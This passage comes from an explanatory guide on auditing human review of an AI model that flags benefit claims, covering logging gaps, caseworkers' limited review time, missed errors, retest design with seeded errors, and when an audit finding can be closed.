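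| Effect | 600 claimants can't find out whether anyone judged their case | Most reviews fall short of the manual | Caseworkers confirmed about 800 wrong flags in one quarter |
| Kind of gap | Auditability | Oversight | Oversight |
| Grade | Moderate | Significant | Significant |

All three gaps could cost people their income. The first is only moderate because the office can identify the 600 claimants, decide their cases again and repay anyone it wrongly cut off. The other two affect everyone whose claim the model flags.

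The 60 documents went unopened mostly because of the shortage of time described in the second finding. Caseworkers with two and a half minutes per case can't open everything, though the result looks like an operating fault and a manager might want to discipline them.

**Missing review entries.** The office should remove the second screen and make the letter system refuse to send a letter until the log has stored a review. Other caseworkers should then decide the 600 cases again, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each. If 8% of these flags are wrong, as in the random sample, they would find about 48 wrong flags. They must enter their decisions under the current date, because filling in the old entries would falsify the log.

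To retest, the auditor matches the ledger against the review log for a full quarter after the repair. She also uses a test copy of the system to try sending a letter without a review. She can close the finding if every case has an entry in the log and the system blocks the letter. The office will still never know whether anyone reviewed the 600 cases the first time.

**The caseworkers have too little review time.** Reviewing all 12,000 flags for ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours a quarter, so each of the eight caseworkers would have to spend a little over four hours a day on reviews instead of one. Or the office could raise the model's threshold so that it flags only 48 claims a day, which is as many as caseworkers can review in their present hours, but the office would then miss some overpayments.

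The easiest option is to change "ten minutes" in the manual to "two minutes", but that would remove the difference only on paper and leave every review as hurried as before. The auditor should accept a shorter time only if a trial shows that caseworkers catch enough errors in that time. For the retest, she repeats the capacity test for a full quarter.

**Missed errors.** The office should first give caseworkers enough time and stop managers from querying every rejection. This may not raise the catch rate near 87.5%, and about 800 people a quarter would wrongly lose payments while the office tried. Until reviewers pass a retest, the office should stop using flags to end payments and have caseworkers phone the claimants instead. It should also ask the supplier for a more accurate model, which would lower the catch rate reviewers need.

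The retest needs 100 new seeded errors, because caseworkers may remember the old ones, and 100 new control cases. At the present error rate, the pass mark is 94 errors caught. If a new random sample confirmed that only 2% of flags were wrong, reviewers would need to catch 50% of the errors, and the pass mark would be 60, which puts the whole 95% interval above 50%. The auditor must set the pass mark and a limit on wrongly rejected controls before the test begins.

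### Why more logging would repair only one of them

An office with these three findings may want to buy a better logging system, because a supplier can install one without the office hiring caseworkers or challenging the model. Suppose it does, and the new system records every review in full, including a written reason that takes the caseworker 30 seconds to write.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
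| Cases with a review entry | 11,400 of 12,000 | 12,000 of 12,000 |
| Review hours in the quarter | 480 | 480 |
| Average time to judge each of the 12,000 flags | 144 seconds | 114 seconds |
| Seeded errors caught | 12 of 100 | No reason to expect more |

The new system closes the first finding for future cases. It makes the second worse, because writing reasons takes up review time. The third stays open, because a log entry doesn't help a caseworker notice that a deposit was a loan repayment. If the catch rate stayed at 12%, caseworkers would still confirm about 845 of the 960 wrong flags in a quarter, and each confirmation would have a complete record.

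Better logs would still help the auditor find causes. She could separate the 60 misses from the 28 only because the log showed which documents caseworkers had opened.

### Closing a finding

A gap isn't repaired until the planned fix has been carried out. On its summary page for the chat tools report, the VA Office of Inspector General gives each recommendation one of three statuses: open, closed and implemented, or closed and not implemented. All three recommendations were still open in July 2026, although the department had agreed to them. The "closed and not implemented" status is useful because it keeps a record of refused or abandoned repairs, which might otherwise disappear from the list.

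Management's statement that a repair is complete is also only a stated control. FedScoop reports that IRS managers said they had already implemented the recommendation on data quality. An auditor would want to see the new procedure and the test documents for an AI use that has since gone through it. Someone who didn't carry out the repair should do the retest, and should wait until the initial attention to the problem has faded.

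A significant finding also needs an interim measure, because the repair may take months. The VA's target date is ten months after the report, and clinicians could keep adding unlabelled AI text to patients' records until then. The department could ask them to type a standard phrase into any note drafted with a chat tool. Some would forget, but investigators could find the labelled notes by searching for the phrase.

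The auditor should record which version of the system she retested. If the benefits office passes the retest in March and the supplier replaces the model in May, the seeded errors may no longer resemble the mistakes the new model makes. The auditor should then reopen the finding on missed errors and keep it open until reviewers pass a new test.
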